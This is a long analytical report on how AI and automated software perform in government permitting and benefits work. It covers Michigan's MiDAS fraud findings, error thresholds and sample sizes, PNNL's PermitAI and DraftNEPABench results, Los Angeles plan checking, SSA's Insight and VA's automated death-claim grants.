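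The final review covered 49,910 people, some with more than one case. The agency didn't say how many of them had a finding reversed, but its figures give a range. It reversed about 44,100 cases, so at most 44,100 people had a reversal. Anyone without a reversal in the review must have had one of the remaining cases, which number about 23,600 and include all the appeals. So at most 23,600 people had no reversal in the review, and at least 26,000 had one. The agency therefore withdrew fraud findings against between 26,000 and 44,000 people, plus an unknown number who won on appeal.

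It is also unclear how often the computer acted alone. In the table, the computer's share is 64% of unappealed cases, but the agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8% of all findings might count as "auto-adjudicated". A case passed through several stages, and staff could handle one and the computer the next. Even when staff made the finding, they could be following the same decision trees.

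By 2017, the state was refunding $20.8 million. About 3,000 people later shared a $20 million settlement. The group was small because a court ruling limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). By a budget office's measure, though, MiDAS had looked like a success. The fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

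### Choosing a threshold

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, such as an 80% chance that an applicant qualifies. The agency chooses a threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. Raising the threshold prevents some wrongful approvals but adds wrongful denials, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better system or better information about each case.

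The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Call the cost of a wrongful denial D, the cost of a wrongful approval A, and the chance that the applicant qualifies p. Denying her has an expected cost of p × D, because the denial is a mistake only if she qualifies. Approving her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. Approval is the cheaper choice when

p > A / (A + D)

If wrongful approvals and wrongful denials are equally bad, the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of qualifying. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful approval, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. In that case, for an applicant with a 20% chance of qualifying, approval has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and denial has an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the rule favors approval even though she probably doesn't qualify. This assumes that about 20% of the people who score 20% qualify, and likewise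 for other scores.

The same ratio can change which of two systems an agency should prefer. The strict system below makes the mistakes in the first table. The lenient one makes more mistakes overall but fewer wrongful denials.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 700 | 300 |
| Wrongful approvals | 300 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Cost if both mistakes count equally | 1,000 | 1,200 |
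| Cost if a wrongful denial counts five times | 3,800 | 2,400 |

The strict system is more accurate, but the lenient one is better for anyone who considers a wrongful denial more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

Agencies can also send doubtful cases to an adjudicator, which requires separate thresholds for automatic approval and denial. Suppose an agency considers a review 0.3 times as bad as a wrongful approval, and reviews are always correct. The software should then approve anyone with at least a 70% chance of qualifying. If wrongful denials are as bad as wrongful approvals, it should deny anyone below 30%. If they are five times as bad, the approval threshold stays at 70%, but the software should deny only those below 6% and send everyone in between to an adjudicator.

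A fraud flag harms honest people when the agency acts on it. If a false accusation is five times as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should accuse someone only when the chance of fraud is above 5/6, or about 83%. In the example of 100,000 claims, the average flagged claim had a 15% chance of being fraudulent. That might justify a phone call, but it is far too low to justify a penalty.

### Who decides how bad each mistake is

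Whether a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful approval is a policy judgment that data can't settle. In a democracy, that judgment belongs first to the legislature. Legislatures seldom write down a ratio, but they set one indirectly through standards of proof, penalties and funding. For example, if claimants must show that they "more likely than not" qualify, the implied threshold is 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. An agency bound by that rule can't approve people with a 20% chance of qualifying, even if its analysts consider wrongful denials worse. But it can use a different ratio where the law leaves it a choice, such as how many documents to request, which cases to send to an adjudicator and when to open a fraud inquiry.

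Within those limits, the agency's leaders decide, subject to the courts and, for federally funded programs, to federal conditions. For example, the U.S. Department of Labor disallowed Michigan's use of averaged wages as proof that people had worked while claiming benefits. State legislators later cut the maximum fraud penalty from 400% to 100%, according to Kohl.

A vendor or programmer has no authority to make this choice, but can end up making it anyway. MiDAS, for example, recorded fraud for every unanswered questionnaire, so claimants bore all the consequences when a letter was lost. An agency can prevent this by having a named official approve the thresholds and publish the reasons, and by requiring the vendor to report how many errors of each kind would result from other settings.

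### How many cases are enough

To estimate a single error rate from a random sample, an agency needs about

n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

cases, where p is the expected error rate, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. For an error rate of about 10% and a margin of two percentage points, the answer is 865.

Telling two error rates apart takes many more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. The number needed from each process is about

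n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With error rates of 10% and 8%, the formula gives about 3,210 cases from the present process and 3,210 from the software. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple both numbers.

Only people who qualify can be wrongfully denied, so to compare wrongful denial rates, the agency needs 3,210 qualified applicants for each process. If 70% of applicants qualify, it would need to review nearly 4,600 applications for each process to find them.

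Running both processes on the same files can save a lot of work, because only the files that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the software corrects the agency's mistake in 4% of files and makes a new mistake in 2%. About 1,200 files would be enough to detect the same two-point difference. If the two processes disagreed more often, the agency would need more files.

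The formulas also assume that the agency picks cases at random, but many internal checks are deliberately not random. Zielinskie and colleagues recommend using predictive models to send the riskiest food-aid cases to reviewers before payment. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but reviewers will find a much higher error rate in those cases than in the whole caseload. An agency that also wants to measure the overall error rate needs a separate random sample.

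### Small groups need larger samples

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 3% of applicants need an interpreter, and the agency makes mistakes in 20% of their cases but only 9.7% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 10%. If the agency reduced the error rate for applicants who need an interpreter to 9.7%, the overall rate would also fall to 9.7%, a change too small to detect in most samples.

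A random sample of 3,210 cases would include about 96 applicants who needed an interpreter, which leaves a margin of about six percentage points either way around an error rate of 10%. The agency should instead oversample this group, drawing perhaps 865 of their cases to get the margin down to two points. When it calculates the overall rate, it then has to weight each group by its actual share of all cases. If it simply combined those 865 cases with 3,000 others, it would get an error rate of 12% instead of 10%.

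Wrongful decisions can also fall more heavily on groups that aren't demographic. In Michigan, people who had moved since they last claimed benefits were at particular risk of being wrongly accused of fraud, because the state sent questionnaires to their old addresses and treated a missing reply as fraud. An agency can identify such groups by asking who would have the most trouble with each step of the process, and then sample each group separately.

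It also has to compare the right rates. Suppose the wrongful denial and wrongful approval rates are both 10% for two groups of 1,000 applicants, but 900 people qualify in one group and 500 in the other. In the first group, the agency wrongly denies 90 people and correctly denies 90, so half its denials are wrong. In the second, it wrongly denies 50 and correctly denies 450, so 10% of its denials are wrong. If two groups qualify at different rates, any system that wrongly denies some people and has equal error rates for both groups will have a higher share of wrong denials in one group, whatever its settings. For someone who qualifies and is about to apply, the wrongful denial rate is the fairer comparison. The share of denials that are wrong is more useful for deciding which group's denials to recheck first.

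## What can AI do in permitting, and what has it achieved?

Most permitting software searches old documents, sorts public comments, drafts parts of reports and checks drawings before an official sees them. It doesn't approve or deny permits, so an agency can't evaluate it just by counting wrongful approvals and denials. Its makers mainly promise to save time. Some of the savings they report are large, but the figures usually cover one step of a long process, and several come from users' impressions.

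### What a federal environmental review contains

A review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) must cover a project's likely effects and the reasonable alternatives, but the agency can still approve a harmful project afterward. A full environmental impact statement explains why the agency is considering the project, describes the land, water, wildlife and communities nearby, and compares how the project and its alternatives, including doing nothing, would affect them. The agency publishes a draft, collects comments, and answers them in the final statement.

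The chapters depend on one another. If a power line moves half a mile to avoid a village, specialists may have to revise what they wrote about wetlands, noise and historic sites. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents who sue often argue that an agency skipped a required review, misjudged how serious the effects were, or failed to consider relevant information or comments.

### Searching old reviews and sorting comments

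The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy research center, is building PermitAI, a set of tools for permitting. The project began under the Biden administration and has continued under Trump, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025).

PermitAI starts from the NEPA Text Corpus (NEPATEC), a collection of old reviews. Agencies had kept these documents in separate systems and inconsistent formats, so a specialist starting a new review often couldn't find earlier ones for the same area. PNNL gathered the files and used software to label each one with details such as the lead agency, location and project type. The August 2025 version holds more than 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *NEPATEC2.0*. Most of the documents added in that version came from the Department of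 Energy, the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Land Management. A search may therefore find no precedent only because another agency hasn't contributed its files.

Two of the tools work directly on this collection: SearchNEPA finds documents by keyword and label, and ChatNEPA answers questions about them in ordinary language. A specialist reviewing a transmission line in New Mexico could use SearchNEPA to look for earlier reviews that mention the same endangered ferret, then ask ChatNEPA what protections were proposed for it.

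A third tool, CommentNEPA, handles letters from the public. It splits each letter into separate comments, extracts the concerns along with supporting quotes, sorts them into categories and summarizes each category. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary code controls the order of these steps and calls on a language model only for narrow tasks within them. The system records every instruction, input and output, so an expert can trace a summary back to the original letters. It also uses experts' ratings of its outputs to choose better instructions for the model.

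In a small backtest, Raab and colleagues ran CommentNEPA on old comments without human help and compared its output with the labels staff produced for real impact statements. Comment sorting suits this kind of test because the archives contain both the letters and the staff's labels. But two careful people can sort the same letter differently, so a mismatch isn't always a software error.

PNNL's slide presentation *PermitAI* reports that CommentNEPA cut the time spent organizing and summarizing comments by an average of 94%. That figure doesn't cover writing responses. The presentation also reports that CommentNEPA classified comments "generally similarly" to experts in more than ten real uses, but that phrase is too vague to serve as an error rate.

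*Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more concrete example from the engineering firm Jacobs, which has its own comment tool. Sorting 2,600 comments by hand took four people four weeks, or about 640 hours. With the software, it took about four hours of data management and one or two hours of running time. But the software figures apply only "once the system is fine-tuned", and they don't appear to include the experts' review of the results, which Jacobs considers essential. The true saving is probably large, but smaller than the difference between these figures.

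### Testing whether AI can draft an impact statement

PNNL and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created a test of how well AI systems draft impact statements. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 tasks in which an AI system writes part of a statement. The tasks come from 22 published statements, and the original sections average 1,266 words and six references.

Nineteen experts who had drafted impact statements prepared the tasks. For each task, an expert wrote instructions, listed the source documents for the original section and made a scoring guide. One task was to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a review of plutonium disposal. The instructions called for five paragraphs, and the scoring guide covered details such as acreage, the visibility of buildings and the distance to the nearest neighbor.

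Acharya and colleagues tested three language models in two setups. In the simpler one, a search program picked out relevant passages and the model wrote a draft from them. In the other, the model worked as a coding agent, a tool built for programmers that can plan, open files, search the web and revise its own work. Each system wrote five drafts per task. Three language models scored every draft from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct and 5 means fully correct and complete.

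Experts also scored the agents' work on 25 of the tasks. The table shows the average scores.

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall | Overall, scored by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 | Not scored |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.61 | 1.63 | 2.21 | Not scored |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.71 | 1.46 | 2.22 | Not scored |
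| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 | 3.43 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 4.10 |

The same models did much better as agents, mainly because their drafts were better organized and more accurate. All six systems wrote clearly, including the three whose accuracy scores were below 2, so a reviewer can't use a draft's clarity to judge its accuracy.

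The experts' scores somewhat overstate the quality of the agents' drafts. Experts had time to read only one draft per agent for each task, so Acharya and colleagues gave them the one that the language models had scored highest out of five. An agency that generated a single draft would often get a worse one. Experts also usually graded tasks they had written. A check with outside experts found no general inflation, though the outsiders were stricter about accuracy.

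Experts and language models both rated Claude Code best but differed on the other two agents. With only 25 tasks, the experts' preference for Gemini CLI over Codex CLI could easily be due to chance.

The experts judged some of Claude Code's drafts to be as good as the published sections or better, but its drafts tended to be long, and impact statements have page limits. Gemini CLI often put data in the wrong place, cited sources inaccurately and used generic language. Some of Codex CLI's drafts were largely usable, while others would have taken more work to fix than to rewrite from scratch.

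Simple descriptive sections, such as those on air quality, were more dependable than sections that required combining data or exercising judgment. However, the language models' scores were about the same or slightly higher on the sections that experts expected to be hardest for people. Acharya and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may come with more detailed instructions, which help an agent.

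Those instructions are a reason for caution about the whole test, because an expert had already chosen the sources and decided what the section should contain, which is a large part of the job. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that the tasks don't reflect the full ambiguity of real permitting decisions, and that models may not notice when their sources are incomplete or contradict each other. Acharya and colleagues add that the scores don't fully reflect whether a section would hold up in court.

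The published sections were imperfect ground truth too. Some lacked citations or described regulations that had since changed, and agents could lose points for finding newer information on the web, which a strict backtest would have withheld. The agents might also have found the published statement itself in their web searches, which would make the task much easier. A published section doesn't show whether the agency's predictions came true. For projects that the agency refused or changed, nobody can observe the effects of the original plan.

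The models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Where the 15% and 50% figures come from

OpenAI's announcement says that 19 experts found that coding agents could save "as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection", or up to about 15% of drafting time. This is an estimate of potential savings. Acharya and colleagues timed the agents, which took an average of 8 to 14 minutes per draft, but did not time people writing sections with and without them. The announcement discusses only OpenAI's own agent, Codex CLI, which the experts scored lowest on average.

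If five hours is 15% of the work, the subsection takes about 33 hours to write. Here too, "up to" gives only the maximum saving. A specialist who saves five hours on one subsection could lose them on another by repairing a bad draft.

Even a reliable 15% saving in drafting time would shorten a review only modestly. Neither OpenAI nor Acharya and colleagues say how much of a review consists of drafting, and few agencies track staff time closely enough to find out. But the median impact statement in 2024 took 2.2 years, or about 26 months, so a 15% saving would be about four months even if drafting took up all of that time. If drafting took up a quarter of it, the saving would be about one month. OpenAI's drafting estimate therefore can't support its forecast that average approval times for federally reviewed projects will fall "from months to weeks".

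The claim of 50% savings seems to rest instead on testers' impressions of document research, which is one part of their job. In its slides, PNNL says PermitAI delivers "efficiency gains of up to 50%" for federal experts. The only matching figure elsewhere in the slides is "around 50% efficiency gains in NEPA research", in a summary of feedback from people who tried SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA. If a specialist spends a fifth of her time on research, halving that research time would free a tenth of her total time.

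Smaller tools may help more agencies sooner. Idaho National Laboratory prepares many short documents that place routine projects in an exempt category. Nally and colleagues report that one developer there spent about a week and a half building a tool that writes the project descriptions. The lab described the savings as considerable but gave no figure. Since exemptions make up most federal reviews, even a small saving on each could add up. The main risk is that a tool wrongly suggests an exemption, because the project would then skip the closer study that might have caught the mistake.

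### How software checks a building plan

Local building permits are better suited to automation because many of the rules are numerical. If a city requires houses to stand at least five feet from the side of the lot, the software has to find the wall and the property line on the site plan, read the drawing's scale, measure the gap and compare it with five feet. It also has to look up the property's zone, since the required distance may vary by zone.

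Comparing a measurement with a rule is trivial, and the hard part is reading the drawing. Architects use different symbols, and a scanned plan may be blurred. If the software mistakes a fence for the property line, it will apply the correct rule to the wrong measurement. A good report would show the applicant which lines the software measured and mark the items it couldn't read, rather than passing or failing them.

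Some rules can't be checked by measurement alone. Deciding whether a house fits the character of its neighborhood requires judgment, and checking whether a beam is strong enough takes engineering calculations as well as the drawing.

Los Angeles County began piloting this kind of software after the fires of January 2025. Its tool, Archistar's eCheck, compares plans with zoning rules. The pilot opened in July 2025 to owners of damaged single-family homes in parts of Altadena and Sunset Mesa, according to LA County (2025). Slides for a January 2026 workshop, from LA County (2026), show that the tool also covers building-code items such as room sizes, stairways, ventilation and smoke alarms. It could not yet check structural plans, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so human reviewers still had to check those.

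Gordon, writing for Archistar, reports that the company had processed nearly 200 plans since mid-July, with up to 30 categories of checks on each, and that people were checking the software's results. These figures show how much the tool was used, but not how often it missed a violation or reported one that wasn't there.

### Faster intake and faster decisions

In Los Angeles, homeowners use the software to check their plans before submitting them to the city, according to the City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*. MyNewsLA reports that in the county's version, the check could take up to 10 business days, and the owner could then attach the resulting report to a permit application.

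A pre-check could help a good deal if it spares an owner a round of corrections, which can take weeks. But it also moves work to before the city starts counting days. If a permit used to take 100 days and now takes 80 after a 14-day pre-check, the city would record a saving of 20 days, but the owner would have saved only six.

Archistar's *Fast-tracked online building permit assessment* quotes a user who saw "roughly 50% time-savings from the zoning perspective". The quote doesn't include the number of projects or what the user compared them with. Zoning is also only one of several reviews. If zoning takes 10 days and a structural review running at the same time takes 30, halving the zoning time still leaves the applicant waiting 30 days.

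Owners in the pilot volunteered, so they may have been better organized or had better architects than other applicants. Los Angeles also changed its rules during the recovery. Fox-Sowell reports that a separate city pilot let qualifying homes of up to three stories skip the plan check, though inspectors would still visit after construction. If average permit times fell, a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effect of the software from that of the rule changes.

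Honolulu's reported improvement is much larger. According to the website AI Home Building, an AI screening tool cut the wait for a plan to reach a reviewer from six months to two or three days. An anonymous website is weak evidence for so large a claim, and even if the figure is accurate, it excludes the time the reviewer then takes to examine the plan.

Whether automatic screening shortens the wait for a permit depends on what caused the wait. If applications were stuck because nobody had time to check them for missing pages, screening removes that bottleneck. If the city has too few reviewers, the applications will wait for a reviewer instead. To find out which problem it has, a city would need to record when each application arrives, when a reviewer first opens it, and when the city issues or refuses the permit.

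### Delays that software can't remove

Many large projects have to wait for events outside the office. A biologist who needs to count nesting birds, for example, has to wait for the nesting season. Software can find an earlier survey of the same site, which may help plan the new one, but it can't establish which birds are there now. An AI agent might write the other chapters in an afternoon, which saves labor, but if staff would have drafted them during the survey anyway, the final statement won't be finished any sooner.

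Agencies also wait for each other. Eric Beightel, a former director of the federal Permitting Council, told the workshop that differing definitions and data sources cause misunderstandings between agencies. Shared data standards could reduce these misunderstandings, but they wouldn't settle a real disagreement, such as whether a new road would harm a salmon stream.

Lawsuits can add further delay, and their number and outcome depend heavily on the courts. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less with environmental reviews. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reports that opponents kept suing, but that only three lower-court rulings had since thrown out an agency's action. Any reduction in court delays since the ruling should not be attributed to AI drafting tools.

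Applicants cause some of the delay. They change their designs, take weeks to return corrections, or run out of money. In the Los Angeles fire zones, AI Home Building puts permitting at about 100 days of a rebuild that takes roughly a year. It also reports that 53.5% of owners of destroyed properties hadn't applied for a permit, which it attributes to insurance. The figures need confirmation from a better source, but the reasoning is sound, because a plan checker can't help owners who can't afford to rebuild.

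Staff cuts could also cancel out some of the gains. Route Fifty noted in 2025 that nobody yet knew how the Trump administration's cuts would affect its permitting plans. An agency that loses half its biologists while adopting a drafting tool may end up slower, and it would be hard to tell from its overall figures whether the tool helped.

### Public comments and tribal consultation

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group, accepts that searchable archives could help the public as well as agencies. It worries more about using AI to sort comments, because comments are one of the few ways communities and tribes can speak directly to the officials making a decision.

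Average accuracy does not adequately address this concern. If a tool handles 98% of 2,600 comments correctly, it still mishandles 52, and one of them could be the only letter that mentions a burial ground. Workshop participants warned that AI has trouble with cultural nuance and polite dissent, which makes such a letter harder to classify than a form letter. An agency should therefore test how often the tool misses concerns raised by only one or two people, and report that rate separately from average accuracy.

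When someone at the workshop asked what people could do if AI misrepresented their comments, the Jacobs speakers replied that experts review and approve the AI's output. This review helps only if the experts look at the original letters as well as the summaries. Raab and colleagues warn that misread or ignored comments could lead to lawsuits and a loss of public trust, which is one reason they give for making every step traceable.

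Junior staff have traditionally learned the job partly by reading such letters. Jacobs said its junior staff now learn to work with the tools instead, but participants worried that agencies could end up with too few experienced people to check the software.

Consultation with tribes raises a further problem, because tribal nations are governments, and their dealings with federal agencies involve more than submitting comments. PNNL's *PermitAI* project page lists letters from tribal leaders among the correspondence its software can sort. Sorting could help the right official answer a letter sooner, but it would not be a substitute for consultation. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center wants agencies to keep people responsible for these exchanges and to disclose when they use AI. PNNL says its tools "support, not replace" expert review.

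### Old mistakes and invented citations

The conservation group also objects that old reviews contain outdated assumptions and weak analysis, which AI could copy into new ones. PermitAI's presenters conceded in a webinar that the system doesn't track whether a court has ruled against a document or whether the document relies on outdated information. A specialist could therefore reuse a well-written passage on caribou without learning that a judge had rejected it. PNNL's lead scientist said at the 2025 workshop that his team hoped to link documents to their litigation history but considered this a major challenge.

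Language models can also cite studies that don't exist. According to a 2026 presentation to the National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP), agencies were already receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations and incorrect references to regulations. In a well-known federal example from outside permitting, the Trump administration's May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited nonexistent studies, a case that PolitiFact examined.

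In permitting, opponents could use such errors to challenge a decision. *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, advises companies to make sure that agencies document and supervise their use of AI. It also notes that the Interior Department, which says AI is already streamlining its reviews, has ordered that a human stay involved.

PNNL is developing software that checks a draft's citations against current regulations and suggests corrections. Such checks should catch citations to repealed rules or nonexistent studies. Catching a real study that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder, and a specialist may still have to read the study.

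## What can AI do in benefits processing, and what has it achieved?

Software handles more of a case in benefits work than in permitting, and in at least one federal program it can grant claims without human involvement. Agencies use it to read documents, match records, find missing facts, check draft decisions, recommend outcomes and help with appeals, but they have seldom measured the results well.

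Such tools are common in food aid, where Congress has tied part of each state's costs to its payment error rate. In spring 2026 the Urban Institute, a research organization, surveyed state SNAP agencies with their association, APHSA. Of the 39 that answered, 32 were using or considering AI or automation to lower that rate. This figure is loose, because states that were only considering it may never adopt it, and "automation" can mean a simple script. On a narrower and more informative question, 16 states said they already had tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review, and another 15 were considering them. Fifteen states also said they had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time to work on accuracy. A state that buys software might therefore report fewer errors while its applicants wait longer.

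### Reading documents and matching records

Michigan's SNAP agency has used text recognition for several years, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*. The software scans documents such as pay stubs and enters the information into the case, and staff can check the entries. A misread digit can change a family's benefit, so the agency needs to know how often the software enters wrong figures and how often a clerk would.

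Matching compares what the claimant reported with other records. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model to spot thieves who redirect a veteran's payments to their own bank account, and sends the flagged changes to investigators. VA says that only one or two in every 1,000 account changes are fraudulent, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress. Even if the model caught every theft and wrongly flagged just 1% of honest changes, it would flag five to ten honest changes for each fraudulent one, so it makes sense to have investigators check them.

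Some states also use software robots, which are scripts that move information between systems by working through an agency's screens as a clerk would. A robot might open a case, copy a new address into it and press "submit". It follows fixed instructions and does not learn from past cases. The Department of Agriculture's case studies of robots in SNAP show that the average number of days to a decision rose in Connecticut.

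The rise doesn't by itself show that the robots slowed the work. A surge in applications or a loss of staff could easily add more time than the few minutes of typing a robot saves on each case. The average can also rise because the mix of cases it covers has changed. Suppose an office gets 400 simple applications that take 5 days each and 600 complicated ones that take 20, for an average of 14 days. If robots take over the simple ones and the office reports only the cases its workers decide, the average becomes 20 days, even though no applicant waits longer than before. To find out which explanation is right, a state would have to compare similar cases handled with and without the robots during the same months.

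Finding missing facts is harder to automate than copying known ones, because the software has to work out what a file lacks. Colorado's tools for suggesting questions to unemployment adjudicators are an example of software that looks for missing facts.

### Social Security's check on draft decisions

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has one of the most developed tools for checking decisions before they go out. Its disability program pays people who can't work because of a medical condition expected to last at least a year or end in death. Someone whose claim is refused can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to the Appeals Council. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that judges have long differed widely in how they decide similar claims.

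SSA's tool, Insight, checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. It extracts the findings and reasons from the text, retrieves the claimant's records from SSA's case system, and compares the two using a mixture of coded rules and machine learning. For example, different rules apply to claimants of different ages, so Insight can alert the writer if a draft cites the rule for people in their early fifties but the claimant's date of birth makes her 57. It doesn't determine whether she is disabled or suggest how to fix the draft.

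Insight depended on many years of earlier work. SSA moved its files into electronic systems in the 1990s and 2000s. Members of the Appeals Council then turned the agency's policy into a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision, and SSA built the tree into a form that staff filled in as they analyzed each case. The form recorded why the Council sent cases back, so the office could see which errors were most common and where they occurred. The office found that nearly all of these errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave an acceptable result.

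The office that supports the Appeals Council did much of this without a special budget. It raised the productivity of its existing staff, used the time saved for data work, and looked for lawyers who also knew statistics or programming. One member of its adjudicative staff proposed Insight, and the office gave that person time away from ordinary legal work to develop it. SSA later spent millions of dollars turning the prototype into a system for thousands of users, and experienced staff labeled old decisions to train it.

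SSA tried Insight with volunteers in early 2017. It found no slowdown in case processing, and most of the users it surveyed considered the alerts accurate and easy to interpret. SSA extended the tool to all appeals staff in late 2017 and to hearing offices in late 2018. Its internal studies have since associated using Insight with more efficient processing and better work, such as writers fixing more of the problems in their drafts.

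This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The first users were volunteers, who may not have been typical of the staff. As of 2022, Glaze and colleagues considered the formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy to be limited. The office's rise in productivity, from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, shouldn't be credited to Insight, because nearly all of it came before the tool was in general use.

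Insight can catch a wrong regulation or a missing finding, errors that can send a case back for another hearing. But a draft decision could pass all 30 checks and still reach the wrong result, for example because it is wrong about how much pain the claimant is in. To show that Insight also makes awards and denials more accurate, experts would have to decide the same cases independently.

### Michigan's SNAP case reader

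Michigan began using a similar idea in food aid in 2026, but it checks cases before a payment instead of before a written decision. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told legislators that staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The new AI tool reads cases line by line for mistakes. Knezek said it could scan every case before the money went out and flag those most likely to contain a payment error. The tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. The department says eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

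Michigan Advance's report of what officials said includes no figure for how many errors the tool finds or how many of its flags are false. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, asked how well the state had tested it. Michigan could first test the tool on the random sample of cases that its quality control reviewers have already re-examined by hand.

Software that looks for errors before the state pays benefits will also miss families wrongly denied them. Michigan has less reason to use the tool to check for wrongful denials because the payment error rate leaves them out. The state could check for them by having the software review denials before the letters go out.

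Knezek also described the tool as a way to target the cases "most likely for fraud", but a payment error is not the same as fraud. Treating a missing pay stub as suspected fraud would repeat one of the mistakes made with Michigan's unemployment system, although this tool, unlike Michigan's, is supposed to leave the decision to staff.

### From recommending an outcome to deciding it

Predicting a case's outcome can be useful even if nobody uses the prediction to decide the case. SSA's appeals office built a model to estimate each claimant's chance of an award and moved the most likely awards to the front of the queue. The model was badly calibrated, identifying about 10% of cases as likely awards when the average rate of full awards was 2.5% to 3%. This did little harm when the model was only used to order the queue, but it would have been dangerous to use it as a guide to who should be paid.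 The office hid the predictions from adjudicators so that they wouldn't be influenced.

Other agencies have gone further, or planned to. Wisconsin used a model trained on past unemployment claims to help with its pandemic backlog. VA listed a tool called Smart Ratings Recommendation that would propose a disability rating for an employee to approve. But a spokesperson told The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, that VA had paused the tool indefinitely.

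VA already lets software decide some claims in a different program, which pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died of service-related causes. The software scans papers such as the application and the death certificate, extracts the data and applies coded rules. If the claim meets every rule, the software can grant it, authorize the payment and write the letter without human involvement. The software never denies a claim. It sends any claim it can't grant to an employee.

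VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 of these grants and estimates that the system granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, leaving out papers such as those used to confirm a marriage. At least 7,000 notices omitted the findings in the claimant's favor, which the law requires them to include. Those findings bind VA in later reviews, so a claimant who isn't told about one may argue a point that VA has already accepted.

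Other defects were much less serious, such as listing disabilities in the wrong order on an internal form. But at least 2% of the grants, about 190 claims, led to improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. In some of these claims, the software granted benefits for a death unrelated to military service or didn't verify that the claimant was eligible. In others, it used the wrong start date or left out extra money for a surviving spouse who needed a caregiver.

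A backtest that checked only whether each payment was right could have scored this system as high as 98%, and it would have missed the faulty letters. VA's own checks had the same weakness. Its checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly and reached the right result, while the checklist for employees' decisions also covered the evidence and the notice.

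VA OIG didn't review a matching sample of employees' decisions in the same way, so we can't tell from its figures whether people would have done better. Employees probably made some of the same mistakes. VA's manual required a long written explanation, for example, but staff said that claims processors, like the system, often wrote a short one. VA dropped the requirement for everyone after seeing VA OIG's findings. But a faulty rule in an automated system repeats its error in every claim it's applied to. An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, the month before VA says it began phasing in the system. VA closed the analyst's report that month, and VA OIG was still finding similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

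The PACT Act, a 2022 law that widened benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required VA to send Congress a plan for modernizing its systems. One of the law's principles for the plan was to avoid end-to-end automation. VA's plan didn't disclose that this program was already automated from end to end. After the review, VA consulted its lawyers about the plan and said it was moving the claims to a new automation platform.

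### Appeals

Nevada has worked with Google on a tool for unemployment appeals. The tool reads the record of a hearing and drafts a decision for the referee, the official who hears the case. Nevada officials said in 2024 that it would cut the time to write a decision from several hours to about five minutes. They made this forecast before the tool was in regular use, so it isn't evidence that the tool has saved time. Five minutes may be enough to produce a draft, but a referee will need much longer to check it against an hour of testimony.

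Ordinary software can also do a lot of damage in appeals. VA is preparing to settle a class action over an old tracking system that closed veterans' appeals by mistake without telling them, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*. As many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025 could be reopened. The problem came to light after veterans and their families reported hearing nothing about their appeals. An agency testing a new appeals tool should therefore check whether cases go missing, as well as whether the drafts are sound.

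### Veterans' disability claims

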